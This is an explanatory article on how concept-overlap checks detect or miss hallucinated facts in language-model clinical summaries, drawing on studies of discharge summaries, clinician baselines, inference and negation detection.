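The notes averaged 29 sentences, so about 35% would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same notes, but it could easily exceed the 10% in the invented case.

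Checking a sample of flags shows how often they are right and why the others are wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on answers to questions about heart disease guidelines. Of these, 284 (47%) were true hallucinations and 235 (39%) were mistakes by the verifier. Most of the rest were differences between sources, and 37 arose because the versions did not match. Of the items flagged in all four arms of the study, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. A hospital could use a similar signal by generating several summaries of the same record and giving priority to unmatched concepts that appear in all of them, although fabrications that appear in only one summary would then get lower priority.

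### A rule for sentences

Adams and colleagues used cut-offs to clean training data. They compared about 1 million sentences that clinicians had written in the "Brief Hospital Course" sections of MIMIC-III with the earlier notes from the same stays. A sentence counted as supported only if all its medical entities (diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and tests) had a match in the notes and its BERTScore precision was at least 0.75.

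BERTScore compares texts using the vectors that a neural network assigns to their words in context. For each word in the clinician's sentence, the program finds the most similar word in a few relevant sentences from the notes. It then averages these similarities to get the precision. This lets it detect unsupported content that isn't a medical entity.

| Entities in the sentence | BERTScore precision | Share of sentences | Result |
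|---|---|---|---|
| No unsupported entities | 0.75 or higher | 41% | Supported |
| No unsupported entities | Below 0.75 | 9% | Unsupported |
| At least one unsupported | 0.75 or higher | 22% | Unsupported |
| At least one unsupported | Below 0.75 | 28% | Unsupported |

The two conditions catch different problems. One clinician wrote that a chest tube had been removed "without complications". The notes confirmed the removal but did not mention complications, so the sentence had an unsupported entity despite its high BERTScore precision of 0.88. Another sentence said that social workers had supported a woman after a stillbirth. All its medical entities had matches, but the notes did not mention social work, and the precision was only 0.70.

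A rule that flagged every sentence with at least one unsupported entity would have flagged half of the clinicians' own sentences, largely because only about 60% of the entities in their summaries could be found in the notes. The rule is therefore strict, although a model that sees only the notes should have fewer sentences flagged.

A percentage cut-off would not be much more flexible for single sentences. In this collection, 14% of sentences had no medical entities, so their rate was undefined, and 30% had exactly one. For a sentence with one entity, the rate is either 0% or 100%, so cut-offs of 10% and 90% give the same result.

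### No natural boundary

Adams and colleagues looked for a gap in the rates of unsupported entities that would separate well-supported summaries from poorly supported ones, but found "no clear coverage boundary". The rates were spread fairly evenly, and fewer than 2,000 of more than 45,000 summaries had no unsupported entities. A small change in the cut-off would therefore have moved many summaries across it. Generated summaries may have a different pattern, so a hospital should plot the rates of its own to check for a gap.

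They also tested dropping summaries from the training data if more than 10% of the entities were unsupported or the notes covered fewer than 75% of the words. As an alternative, they kept every summary but had another model rewrite the unsupported sentences. The table shows the results for the Longformer model. Coverage is the share of the supported entities in the clinician's summary that also appear in the generated summary.

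| Training data | Summaries | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45,000 | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Filtered | 6,000 | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 45,000 | 5.6% | 57.1% |

The filter halved the hallucination rate but discarded 87% of the data and slightly reduced coverage. Rewriting did better on both hallucination rate and coverage. The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same entity matching to select sentences for rewriting and to score the results. A clinician rated summaries of 10 patients for factual consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 1.5 for the original data, 3.2 for the filtered data and 3.5 for the rewritten data. The filtered data also produced less fluent summaries than the original data, which the researchers attribute to the small number of training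 examples.

### Zero tolerance

A hospital or company may decide that even one error of certain kinds is unacceptable. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes such a rule at the drug company GSK, where a model turned Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English narratives. The team treated an invented or mistranslated drug name as a "never event", a hospital-safety term for a serious error that should be entirely preventable.

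The rule uses GSK's in-house dictionary for drugs, which links brand names to generic ones, and MedDRA, which has about 28,000 Preferred Terms, for side effects. If a drug or side effect appears in only one of the two texts, the program takes the report out of normal processing for correction or review, no matter how many other terms match.

In a random sample of 20 reports, the program caught every invented drug name that human reviewers had found, but 20 reports are too few to show that it would catch all such errors. The program could not recognise misspelled names, so if a translation spelled a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another, the program matched the correct spelling and missed the mistake.

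The rule worked less well for side effects. Many had no match even in the human translations used to train the model. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because side effect names contain more ordinary words, which translators can express in different ways. Zero tolerance is therefore more practical for drugs than for symptoms.

The rule would also need to change before it could check summaries. A translation should keep everything, so a drug that appears in either text but not the other is suspicious. A summary can leave drugs out, so the program should flag only those that appear in the summary but not in the record.

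GSK used zero tolerance for only some checks. It used a score with an adjustable threshold to screen out documents that were not side-effect reports. The area under the score's ROC curve was 0.80, so it made too many mistakes for a strict rule.

If no errors are acceptable and the check cannot guarantee zero, the remaining option is to stop generating that kind of content. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how Taiwanese developers stopped using their model to generate vital signs. They had already told the model not to add new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They continued to use the model for narrative findings from scans and examinations.

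### Strict and relaxed limits in nursing notes

Allowing a small share of errors may make little difference if the texts are short. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns nurses' speech into written notes. GPT-4o wrote each note, split it into claims and checked each claim against a human transcript of what the nurse had said. The score was the share of claims that the transcript supported, rather than a measure of concept overlap.

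The paper defines two limits for counting a note as hallucinated. Under the strict limit, the score must be below 1.00, which means that at least one claim is unsupported. Under the relaxed limit, it must be below 0.95. However, the paper reports only one set of results, for notes with at least one hallucination, which corresponds to the strict limit.

| Text from which GPT-4o wrote the note | Notes with a hallucination (of 327) | Average share of unsupported claims |
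|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 28 (8.6%) | 2.35% |
| Speech recognition trained on nurses' speech | 26 (8.0%) | 2.51% |
| Speech recognition without this training | 65 (20%) | 8.98% |

The relaxed limit would probably have produced almost the same counts. A single unsupported claim brings the score below 0.95 in any note with fewer than 20 claims, and the transcripts were short, averaging about 37 Chinese characters, four English words and three or four numbers. With human transcripts, an average of 2.35% of the claims in each note were unsupported, but only 8.6% of notes had any unsupported claims. In those notes, the average was about 27%, far above the 5% that the relaxed limit allows.

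A limit of 0.95 would matter more for a long discharge summary, because a summary with 60 claims could contain three unsupported ones and still pass. Two studies with the same limit may therefore apply very different standards if one examines brief notes and the other whole hospital stays.

### Reporting the cut-off

The *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* checklist asks researchers to set thresholds for hallucinations and to state how they calculated the thresholds for their metrics. It also recommends that experts interpret the results using error limits chosen in advance for each use. Choosing the limits in advance makes it harder to pick the most flattering cut-off after seeing the results. Of the 216 studies reviewed for the checklist, 211 did not refer to any reporting standard.

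The checklist doesn't prescribe a cut-off, which is sensible because a figure from one study rarely transfers to another. For a concept check, readers would also need to know the extractor, the terminology release, the matching rule and the typical number of concepts per summary. They would need the base rate in the test sample to work out how many flags would be correct in their own hospital.

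## Why correct statements are flagged

A concept check can flag a correct statement even if the extractor finds every mention and assigns the right codes. Sometimes the program has only part of the patient's record, and the fact is in a missing note. In other cases the statement is an inference, such as a diagnosis that follows from the recorded symptoms and test results but isn't named in any note. Both problems affect clinicians' summaries as well as generated ones.

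### How clinicians' own summaries score

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* compared clinicians' summaries in MIMIC-III with the earlier notes and found matches for only 60% of the medical entities in the summaries, even when using codes and embeddings as well as exact wording. By that measure, the clinicians' summaries would have an unsupported-concept rate of about 40%. In one case, a clinician wrote that a woman with a frequent cough had received Robitussin, a cough medicine, both with and without codeine. The notes mentioned a cough but neither drug.

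Some of the 40% may come from extraction errors, such as abbreviations that the software couldn't resolve. But MIMIC-III also leaves out many documents that the clinicians could read. According to Shing and colleagues, it reliably includes only intensive-care notes, discharge summaries, and reports on radiology, echocardiograms and electrocardiograms. Chung and colleagues say it lacks notes from other wards and outpatient clinics. If a ward doctor prescribed a drug after the patient left intensive care, the discharge summary might be the only document in the database that mentions it. The clinicians could also talk to the patient and each other.

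Shing and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only stays with at least one admission note, roughly a tenth of the total.

Mehenni and Zouaq's small language models had basic rates of 38% to 46% on the same database. The clinicians' 40% makes those rates less alarming, since it suggests that clinicians might score about the same. The two studies used different extractors and different numbers of notes, so we can't tell from them whether the models or the clinicians would do better under the same conditions.

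### Doctors and models with the same source

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, two sixth-year medical students already working in a hospital applied the same standard to 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients and 100 that language models had generated. They counted any information about the patient that was not supported by the "Brief Hospital Course", their only source. They allowed general advice, such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed.

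The doctors' summaries contained 286 unsupported or contradicted items, and the generated ones contained 114. Only 15 of the doctors' 286 items contradicted the source. The generated summaries came from five versions of two models, which differed greatly.

| Author | Summaries | Items found | Average per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 286 | 2.86 |
| Llama 2, trained on doctors' summaries | 20 | 52 | 2.60 |
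| Llama 2, trained on the same summaries without their unsupported items | 20 | 31 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4, shown five doctors' summaries | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, shown five without unsupported items | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, shown no examples | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |

The Llama model that learned from doctors' summaries wrote almost as many unsupported items as the doctors did. It had probably learned to include the kinds of detail that doctors add, but it didn't have the information doctors take them from.

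Most of the items flagged in the doctors' summaries were not mistakes. The researchers point out that a doctor may include something that was never documented, that appears in another part of the record, or that changed just before the patient went home. They also say that checking the summaries against such a limited source probably inflated the number of hallucinations found in them.

Labelling the doctors' summaries took each annotator 30 hours, plus 6 hours to resolve disagreements, which was 50% longer than the generated ones took. Working separately, both annotators had marked only 54% of the final items in the doctors' summaries, similar to the 59% for generated ones. They agreed better on how many items each summary contained, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.63 for the doctors' summaries and 0.83 for the generated ones. These disagreements are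 too small to explain the gap between 286 and 114, but the exact counts depend on who did the labelling.

### What a clinician baseline can show

A model's unsupported-concept rate means little without a baseline, which is the rate for clinicians' summaries measured with the same source, extractor and matching rule. If the clinicians' rate is 40%, a rate of 38% for the model is weak evidence that it invents facts.

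But a model that matches the clinicians may be less trustworthy than they are. A clinician can know about a drug from a conversation or a missing note. The model has only the text it received, so any drug it names that isn't in that text is a guess. Gaps in the record therefore excuse much of the clinicians' 40% but very little of the model's.

A better baseline would be summaries written from the same notes the model used, by clinicians who had never met the patient. Concepts flagged as unsupported in these summaries would come mainly from inference, mistakes and faults in the check, all of which can also affect a model's summary.

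*Researchers*, a Healthcare Innovation news report on a study of 100 hospital stays, reports that physicians' accounts were as likely as those of language models to contain hallucination-type errors. The study team suggests that the physicians may have had new information that was not yet in the notes, or that people may misremember what happened over a hospital stay. A concept check can't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the statement has no match in the record.

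### Would fuller records help?

Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, traced where doctors get the information they put in discharge summaries. They split 24 summaries from five Japanese hospitals into 772 short segments and looked for each one in the daily notes from the patient's stay. A program accepted segments that shared enough word pairs with the notes, and people checked the other 408. They found that 39% of the segments did not come from the notes, which is very close to the MIMIC-III figure despite the different language, country and method.

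Medical professionals then judged where the missing information had probably come from.

| Probable source | Share of the missing information |
|---|---|
| The patient's past clinical records | 43.3% |
| Referral documents | 18.4% |
| No document (memory or reasoning) | 10.9% |
| Outpatient records | 6.6% |
| Examination results | 5.7% |
| Other documents | 15.1% |

If these judgements are right, adding past records and referral documents would reduce the unsourced share from 39% to about 15%. The 15% is an estimate because the professionals judged what kind of document each fact would come from instead of finding the fact in one.

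Past documents would help most with the patient's history before admission. For events during the stay, about 30% of the missing information had no written source. Diagnoses were also harder to trace than descriptions of events, with 53% of diagnostic segments missing from the notes compared with 37% of descriptive ones. Many correct diagnoses would therefore still be flagged even with fuller records.

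The unsourced share also ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another. Ando and colleagues suspect that differences in the hospitals' record systems explain the range, though with only 24 summaries some of the variation could be chance. A hospital would be unwise to use a published study's figure as its own baseline.

Chung and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a wider search helps. Their system uses a language model as judge, and its judgments matched clinicians' more often when it could search the patient's whole record instead of only the current stay. It also improved as the number of retrieved facts rose from 5 to 50, and was still improving at 50. A concept check can search every note with little extra computation, though a larger record also produces more accidental matches.

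For generated summaries, the most important step is to give the check everything that the model received. If the model received the hospital's medication list but the check searches only the notes, the check will flag drugs that the model copied correctly. Adding documents that the model did not receive is less useful, because it would remove flags from some true statements that the model included without support in its input.

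Ando and colleagues conclude that doctors should edit generated summaries, partly because doctors know some information that isn't written down anywhere. But Chung and colleagues warn that such editing could make automatic checking less accurate, because the doctor adds facts that the record lacks. A hospital can avoid this problem by checking the model's draft before the doctor edits it.

### Why the check cannot follow an inference

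The record of the invented 72-year-old woman strongly suggests heart failure, but a program that searches for the heart failure code won't find it.

Looser matching doesn't solve the problem. Accepting broader or narrower codes has no effect, because an ejection fraction is a measurement, not a type of heart failure. A low threshold for embedding similarity might match the two, but it would then accept heart failure for any patient whose record gave an ejection fraction, even if it was normal. The inference also depends on several findings together, and a check that compares concepts one pair at a time can't combine them. Swollen legs can also be a sign of kidney disease or a blood clot, and furosemide also treats other conditions.

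Inferences are especially common in some parts of a clinical note. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (2024) counted the medical terms in generated notes that did not occur in the conversation and divided that count by the note's length. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, the ratio was relatively high in the assessment and plan, where a doctor interprets the findings and decides what to do. The clinicians' reference notes also contained terms that nobody had used in the conversation. A check that uses the same cut-off for every section would therefore tend to flag the assessment and plan most often, even if the model had reasoned well.

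### When "no family history" is unsupported

Some flags are hard to classify even after a person has reviewed them. For example, Shing and colleagues' models often wrote "no family history" where clinicians had written "non-contributory".

"Non-contributory" means that nothing in the family's medical history seems relevant to the patient's current illness. A busy reader might treat it as equivalent to "no family history", and if it is, the flag is a false alarm. But the clinician may have asked the patient about relatives, whereas the model often had only a blank section in the notes. If the model writes "no family history" because that section is blank, it reports an answer to a question that perhaps nobody asked. A doctor who relied on that answer might not ask about inherited heart disease.

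The flag is therefore reasonable if statements must be supported by the record, although the phrase will often do no harm. Flagging it also has a large effect on the score, because family-history sections are short (the clinicians' versions average 17 words) and one stock phrase can supply most of a section's concepts.

### The case for accepting inferences

*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that literal checks penalise models for doing what clinicians are supposed to do. It calls this "over literal evaluation bias", meaning that a statement is treated as invalid because the source doesn't explicitly contain it. The paper warns that models trained to satisfy such a check may leave out diagnoses that a useful note needs.

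The paper includes a conversation between a doctor and a man who has had burning stomach pain for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. The pain rises into his chest, and he has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The generated note lists peptic ulcer disease and gastro-oesophageal reflux disease. The strict judge, a language model instructed to reject anything not directly stated, marks both as hallucinations.

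The inference-aware judge first checked whether each claim, or an equivalent, appeared in the facts from the conversation. If not, it checked whether a trained clinician could reasonably infer the claim, and labeled the claim hallucinated only if a clinician could not.

The table shows how the paper classifies claims about this patient and how a concept check would probably treat them.

| Relation to the conversation | Claim | Paper's verdict | Concept check |
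|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Penicillin allergy | Supported | Match |
| Medical synonym | "Emesis" for vomiting | Supported | Match, if the terminology lists both |
| Generic name for a brand | Lisinopril for Zestril | Supported | Match, with a drug terminology |
| Inference | Reflux disease | Supported | Flagged |
| Addition with no basis | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated | Flagged |
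| Contradiction | Allergy to sulfonamides instead of penicillin | Hallucinated | Flagged |

A concept check is less literal than the strict judge because it recognises synonyms. The fall in the hallucination rate from 35.2% to 9.1% between the two judges therefore probably overstates how many correct inferences a concept check would flag. In the printed example, ten claims changed from hallucinated to supported. Five were translations into medical language or drug synonyms, and the other five were inferences, which a concept check treats like inventions.

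The inference-aware judge's average was close to the human annotators' 10.4%. This is only moderate evidence that the judge makes the right distinctions, because the judge and the annotators could have flagged different claims and still had similar averages.

The printed note also contains inferences that go too far. The paper describes the two diseases as working diagnoses, but the note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without "suspected" or "probable", before any test results are available. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note records 15 pack-years, which assumes he smoked a pack a day.

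### The case for visible support

Shing and colleagues want clinicians to see where the information in a summary came from. In the design they favour, one program selects sentences from the notes and another rewrites them as a summary. A clinician who doubts the summary can check the selected sentences, and then the original notes. Even a correct diagnosis can't be traced this way if no sentence in the notes supports it.

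An inference written in a summary can also be taken as fact later. If a hospital files the summary that says "heart failure", the next doctor may assume a colleague made the diagnosis. The next summary's source record will also include the phrase, so the concept check will find a match and treat the diagnosis as supported. Chung and colleagues point out that mistakes can persist in old notes after clinicians have corrected them in newer ones, and that their system treats whatever it retrieves as true.

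*Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* argues for restricting even synonyms, because using the same medical terms as the conversation makes a note more consistent and avoids confusion. This seems too strict for clinical work, where clinicians routinely translate "high blood pressure" into "hypertension" and a medical terminology can confirm that the terms match.

The disagreement over inference arises partly because the documents differ. *Beyond Literal Summarization* studied consultation notes. The doctor who saw the patient can review such a note, knows whether reflux disease was the working diagnosis, and can delete it if it wasn't. The reader of a discharge summary may never have met the patient and may not have time to search the notes. Unmarked inferences are therefore more acceptable in a draft consultation note than in a summary for another doctor.

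### Added explanations in lay summaries

Writers may also add background to help their readers. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026), Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues studied summaries of cancer research papers. Five language models checked nearly 20,000 facts against the papers' titles and abstracts, and a fact counted as a hallucination if at least three models rejected it. The average hallucination rate was 40.6% in 121 lay summaries written by people and 9.6% in 105 scientific summaries generated by language models.

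These figures don't show that people invent more than models do. The two sets of summaries covered different papers, and the human-written set was for lay readers while the generated set was for specialists. Stenzl and colleagues acknowledge these differences but think much of the gap comes from context the human writers added to help their readers. Using abstracts as the source may also have contributed, since a fact found only in the body of a paper would count as a hallucination. A fairer test would compare human and generated lay summaries of the same papers, with the full text as the source.

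The study still gives reason for caution when checking summaries written for patients. A sentence explaining that furosemide removes excess fluid and can lower potassium would add "potassium" to the summary's concepts, and the check might flag it. A check could reasonably treat such general explanations more leniently than claims about a particular patient.

### How the adjusted score can excuse a fabrication

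Mehenni and Zouaq meant their adjusted score to allow for inference by also accepting concepts from the clinician's reference summary. It works for the woman with heart failure because her doctor named the diagnosis in that summary. It would often fail for family history, because "non-contributory" and "no family history" don't share a concept.

The adjusted score can also hide a fabrication. Suppose the doctor's summary of the same woman had included the sentence "Warfarin not indicated." The generated summary says that she received warfarin, but her record never mentions the drug. The basic score correctly flags this claim. The adjusted score accepts it because the word "warfarin" appears in the doctor's summary, even though the doctor wrote the opposite. The adjusted rate therefore falls from 1/7 to 0, although the generated summary still contains an invented treatment.

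The adjustment also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a model adds "hypertension" to the summaries of 100 older patients whose source notes don't mention it. If the doctors' summaries show that 70 of them have hypertension, the adjusted score counts only 30 of the additions as unsupported, even though the model had no evidence for any of them. A model that added common diseases to every summary would therefore get a better adjusted score than one that added rare diseases, even if it was no more faithful to the notes.

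Researchers who use the adjusted score should report the basic score beside it and check a sample of the concepts that only the reference supports.

### A separate label for inferences

Another option is to add a third label to "supported" and "unsupported". Stenzl and colleagues call for a method that separates acceptable hallucinations from unacceptable ones. In a summary of a patient's record, the label "inferred" could mark statements that the record doesn't contain but its findings suggest.

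More labels can make agreement harder. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. For single claims from generated summaries, overall agreement was 88.5%, but it fell to 34.0% for claims that at least one clinician labelled "not supported" and 31.1% for those labelled "not addressed" by at least one. Some drop was inevitable because these groups leave out every claim that all three clinicians accepted. Even so, the researchers' system agreed better with the clinicians when the two negative labels were merged. An "inferred" label would probably cause similar disagreements unless it came with clear rules.

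One useful rule would be to require evidence for each flagged concept. If the concept check flags "heart failure", a language model could look for findings that support it, and the summary could show "heart failure (inferred from ejection fraction 35%, leg swelling and shortness of breath)". The reader could then judge the inference and trace each finding to a note, which would address much of Shing and colleagues' objection. This would take less computation than having a language model check the whole summary, because it would apply only to flagged concepts.

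The label also needs limits, because a language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any statement. Even the inference-aware judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* had instructions to reject any specific drug, dose, procedure or test with no equivalent in the source. Without such a rule, a model might accept the invented warfarin because a weak heart can form blood clots. That risk could be a reason to prescribe the drug, but it isn't evidence that the woman took it.

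## Which false statements go undetected

A concept check misses a false statement whenever every medical concept in it also occurs somewhere in the patient's record. The program discards the words around the concepts, and those words often decide whether a statement is true. Consider this summary of the invented 72-year-old woman:

> 72-year-old woman with no type 2 diabetes or hypertension. Admitted with chest pain after a stroke. Echocardiogram normal. Furosemide stopped.

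Everything in this summary except the patient's age and sex is false, but its unsupported-concept rate is 0 because all six of its medical concepts occur in her record. The faithful summary of the same stay scores worse, at 17% when concepts are matched by identical codes.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

The table lists eight kinds of detail that disappear when a program reduces a text to a set of concepts. The chest pain and furosemide come from the worked example, and the creatinine comes from the real summary that Shing and colleagues printed. The other examples are invented.

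| Lost detail | Source record | False summary |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Denies chest pain" | "She had chest pain" |
| Uncertainty | "Possible pneumonia" | "Has pneumonia" |
| Whose condition it is | "Mother had breast cancer" | "History of breast cancer" |
| Time | "Heart attack in 2009" | "Admitted with a heart attack" |
| Dose | "Furosemide 40 mg" | "Furosemide 80 mg" |
| Laboratory value | "Baseline creatinine 1.3" | "Baseline creatinine 1.5" |
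| Body side | "Left hip fracture" | "Right hip fracture" |
| Reason for a drug | "Aspirin to prevent stroke, paracetamol for knee pain" | "Aspirin for knee pain" |

Negation errors are a particular problem because doctors write down many conditions that a patient does not have. A note about a patient with a severe headache may rule out a stroke, meningitis and a brain tumour in one line, and an overlap check would then count all three as support for a summary that says she has them. A model can also make the opposite error and write "no penicillin allergy" for a patient who has one. Asgari and colleagues considered wrong negations the most concerning type of hallucination in their study. These errors appeared mostly in the plan section of the note, and a reader who had not heard the consultation might not be able to tell which version was right.

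Models can also report that something happened when it was only a possibility. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined summaries of phone calls in which doctors arranged to move heart attack patients to another hospital. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the model reported that the patient had received it. The receiving team might then withhold a dose the patient still needed. In 2 of the 31 summaries, the model also listed events in the wrong order.

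A small change in a number can matter too. Doctors judge a new creatinine result against the patient's baseline, so if the summary gives the baseline as 1.5 instead of 1.3, a result of 1.8 looks like a rise of 0.3 when the real rise is 0.5. *CuraView (2026)*, which describes a system for detecting medical hallucinations, gives the example of a daily aspirin dose changed from 81 mg to 325 mg.

Some pure additions also go undetected because the invented part is not a medical concept. The labelling guide used by Seethakantha and colleagues gives the example of an instruction to keep an arm in a sling for "the next 6 weeks" when the source gave no duration. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (Das, Ahmed and Sakib, 2025) describes a summary that gave a patient's age as 45 when the discharge report did not state it. Another summary in the paper advises a patient to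 increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg, although the report suggested an increase without giving a dose.

### How often clinicians find these errors

*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) provides the most useful evidence on how many errors a concept check could find. The researchers trained a Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, on about 82,000 stays at a New York hospital, then used it to summarise 29 other stays of patients from the hospital's HIV clinic. They chose these patients because people treated there often have several other conditions and complicated stays. The summaries contained 245 sentences and drew on 703 notes.

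The researchers highlighted the parts of each summary that the clinicians would judge. These "summary elements" included conditions, drugs, procedures and treatments, as well as actions such as "discharged to home". Six clinicians, with 25 years of practice between them, checked whether each element appeared in the notes from the patient's stay. If it did, they decided whether the summary described it correctly, gave incorrect details, or left out details in a way that could mislead the reader.

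| Clinicians' judgement | Average per summary | Share of all elements | Share of faulty elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect details | 2.86 | 11% | 59% |
| Missing details | 0.93 | 3% | 19% |
| Not in the notes | 1.03 | 4% | 21% |
| Any error | 4.83 | 18% | 100% |

Concept overlap targets elements that are not in the notes, and these were only about a fifth of the faulty elements. Even that share slightly overstates what the method can detect, since some elements were actions that a medical terminology may not cover.

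The clinicians rated 57% of the incorrect details and 37% of the missing details as critical, meaning that they could harm the patient's present or future treatment. A concept check that found every invented element and nothing else would still miss about two critical errors per summary. The clinicians did not rate the severity of invented elements, so the study can't show whether these were more or less dangerous than incorrect details.

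Many incorrect details came from wrongly linking two things. In one case, the model linked azithromycin, an antibiotic, to the prevention of MAC, a bacterial infection that threatens people with advanced HIV. Azithromycin is a standard drug for this purpose, so the statement looked plausible, but it gave the wrong reason for this patient's treatment. Details were often missing because the model failed to connect related facts from different notes. One summary described a patient's ability to walk without mentioning that he used a walker.

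A sentence can be wrong even when the model copies it exactly from the record. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, but by discharge the patient was gravely ill and the recommendation no longer applied. Neither a concept check nor a search for the exact sentence would find the error, because the sentence is in the record. An outdated laboratory result can also go undetected, because the program can find the number in the record without detecting that a later test replaced it.

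Errors also became more common towards the end of the summaries, where the text moved from lists of diagnoses to procedures and post-discharge instructions. The later sentences contained fewer elements, so a concept check has less to compare in the part of the summary where an element is most likely to be wrong.

The proportions may differ for newer models. About 95% of the words in the Longformer's summaries also appeared in the notes, compared with 88% in the clinicians' own summaries. A model that copies this much has little room to introduce new concepts, so one that writes more freely might have a larger share of inventions. The patients also came from one clinic, and the sample was small.

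### Newer error counts

Later studies also find many errors that a concept check would miss. The table gives the share of errors that were inventions, by each study's own definition.

| Study | Text | Errors | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Summaries of hospital stays | About 140 | 21% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from consultations | 191 | 43% |
| Seethakantha and colleagues, before fine-tuning | Discharge instructions | 29 | 38% |
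| Nakano and Imura | Rehabilitation discharge summaries | 19 | 32% |

The other three studies do not include omissions in these totals. Excluding missing details from the Longformer study raises its share from 21% to 26%. The figure for Asgari and colleagues is probably too high for this purpose, because their "fabrications" include any information the consultation did not support, even if it named no medical concept.

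*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) examined 11 summaries from a commercial service at a Japanese hospital. Only 6 of the 19 hallucinations were fabrications, but the two physical therapists who checked them rated 5 of those 6 as major, compared with 5 of the other 13. Fabrications may therefore be more dangerous on average than other hallucinations, which would favour concept overlap, but the sample is far too small to settle the question.

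The type of document can matter more than the model. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) studied German reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors remove a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. They trained seven small models on 1,900 reports and tested them on 100 more. Radiologists compared the summaries from the four best models with the detailed findings in the reports. All four hallucinated in 23% to 25% of their summaries.

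Of 114 hallucinations, 51 (44.74%) involved the wrong side of the body and 35 (30.70%) the wrong vessel or vessel segment. The total of 114 seems to count some errors twice, because only 96 summaries contained a hallucination and seven of these contained two, which would make 103. If the total is 103, the wrong side accounted for about half.

A concept check would miss almost all of these left-right errors. If the program keeps only diseases, drugs, tests and procedures, it discards "left" and "right". Keeping them would help little, because both words may occur in the same report. For example, doctors often insert the catheter through the right groin even when the clot is on the left side of the brain. The check could find some of the vessel errors, since one model's summary included an artery that the report never mentioned. But it would miss a wrong vessel that appears elsewhere in the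 report.

Side errors are probably a smaller share of the mistakes in ordinary discharge summaries than in thrombectomy summaries, which are short and nearly always concern one vessel on one side. Drugs may be the main weakness in discharge summaries. In Deschepper (2026), *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, 31 clinicians reviewed summaries of 30 synthetic discharge letters. The medication section had the lowest share of correct content and the most hallucinations. A medication entry usually combines a name with a dose, a frequency and sometimes a date, so a model can make several kinds of mistake without changing the name.

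Models make similar errors even when they only have to reword a note. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models reword hospital notes. One of the researchers examined a sample of the errors and found that misreading the clinical context was the most common. Wrong measurements, confusion about time and fabrications were also common. In one type of error, a model mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates.

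These counts come from small or older models, or from a service whose model the researchers could not identify. The strongest current models probably make fewer errors, but that does not mean their remaining errors are mostly inventions.

### Detecting negation and uncertainty

One fix is to record whether each text presents a concept as present, absent or uncertain, and to accept a match only if the two texts agree. NegEx, a widely used program from 2001, does this for negation with a list of trigger phrases such as "denies", "no evidence of" and "without". It marks concepts within a few words after a trigger as absent. Some triggers, such as "was ruled out", apply to the words before them instead. NegEx also lists phrases, such as "no increase", that look like triggers but do not mean the condition is absent.

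ConText extends the method with triggers such as "history of" for past conditions, "if" for hypothetical ones and "mother" for a relative's conditions. Many newer tools replace the trigger lists with neural networks trained on labelled notes, and a language model can do the same job from written instructions. Researchers often call the broader task assertion detection.

The next table shows how the worked example changes if the program accepts "diabetes" as a match for "type 2 diabetes". The last column adds a dose comparison.

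| Summary concept | Names only | Negation added | Negation and dose added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, hypertension | Match | Match | Match |
| Heart failure | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Chest pain (false) | Match | Flagged | Flagged |
| Stroke (false) | Match | Flagged | Flagged |
| Furosemide 80 mg (false) | Match | Match | Flagged |
| Warfarin (false) | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Unsupported-concept rate | 29% | 57% | 71% |

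Negation detection raises the number of false facts found from one to three. It requires little computation and addresses a common error, so it is probably the first improvement to make.

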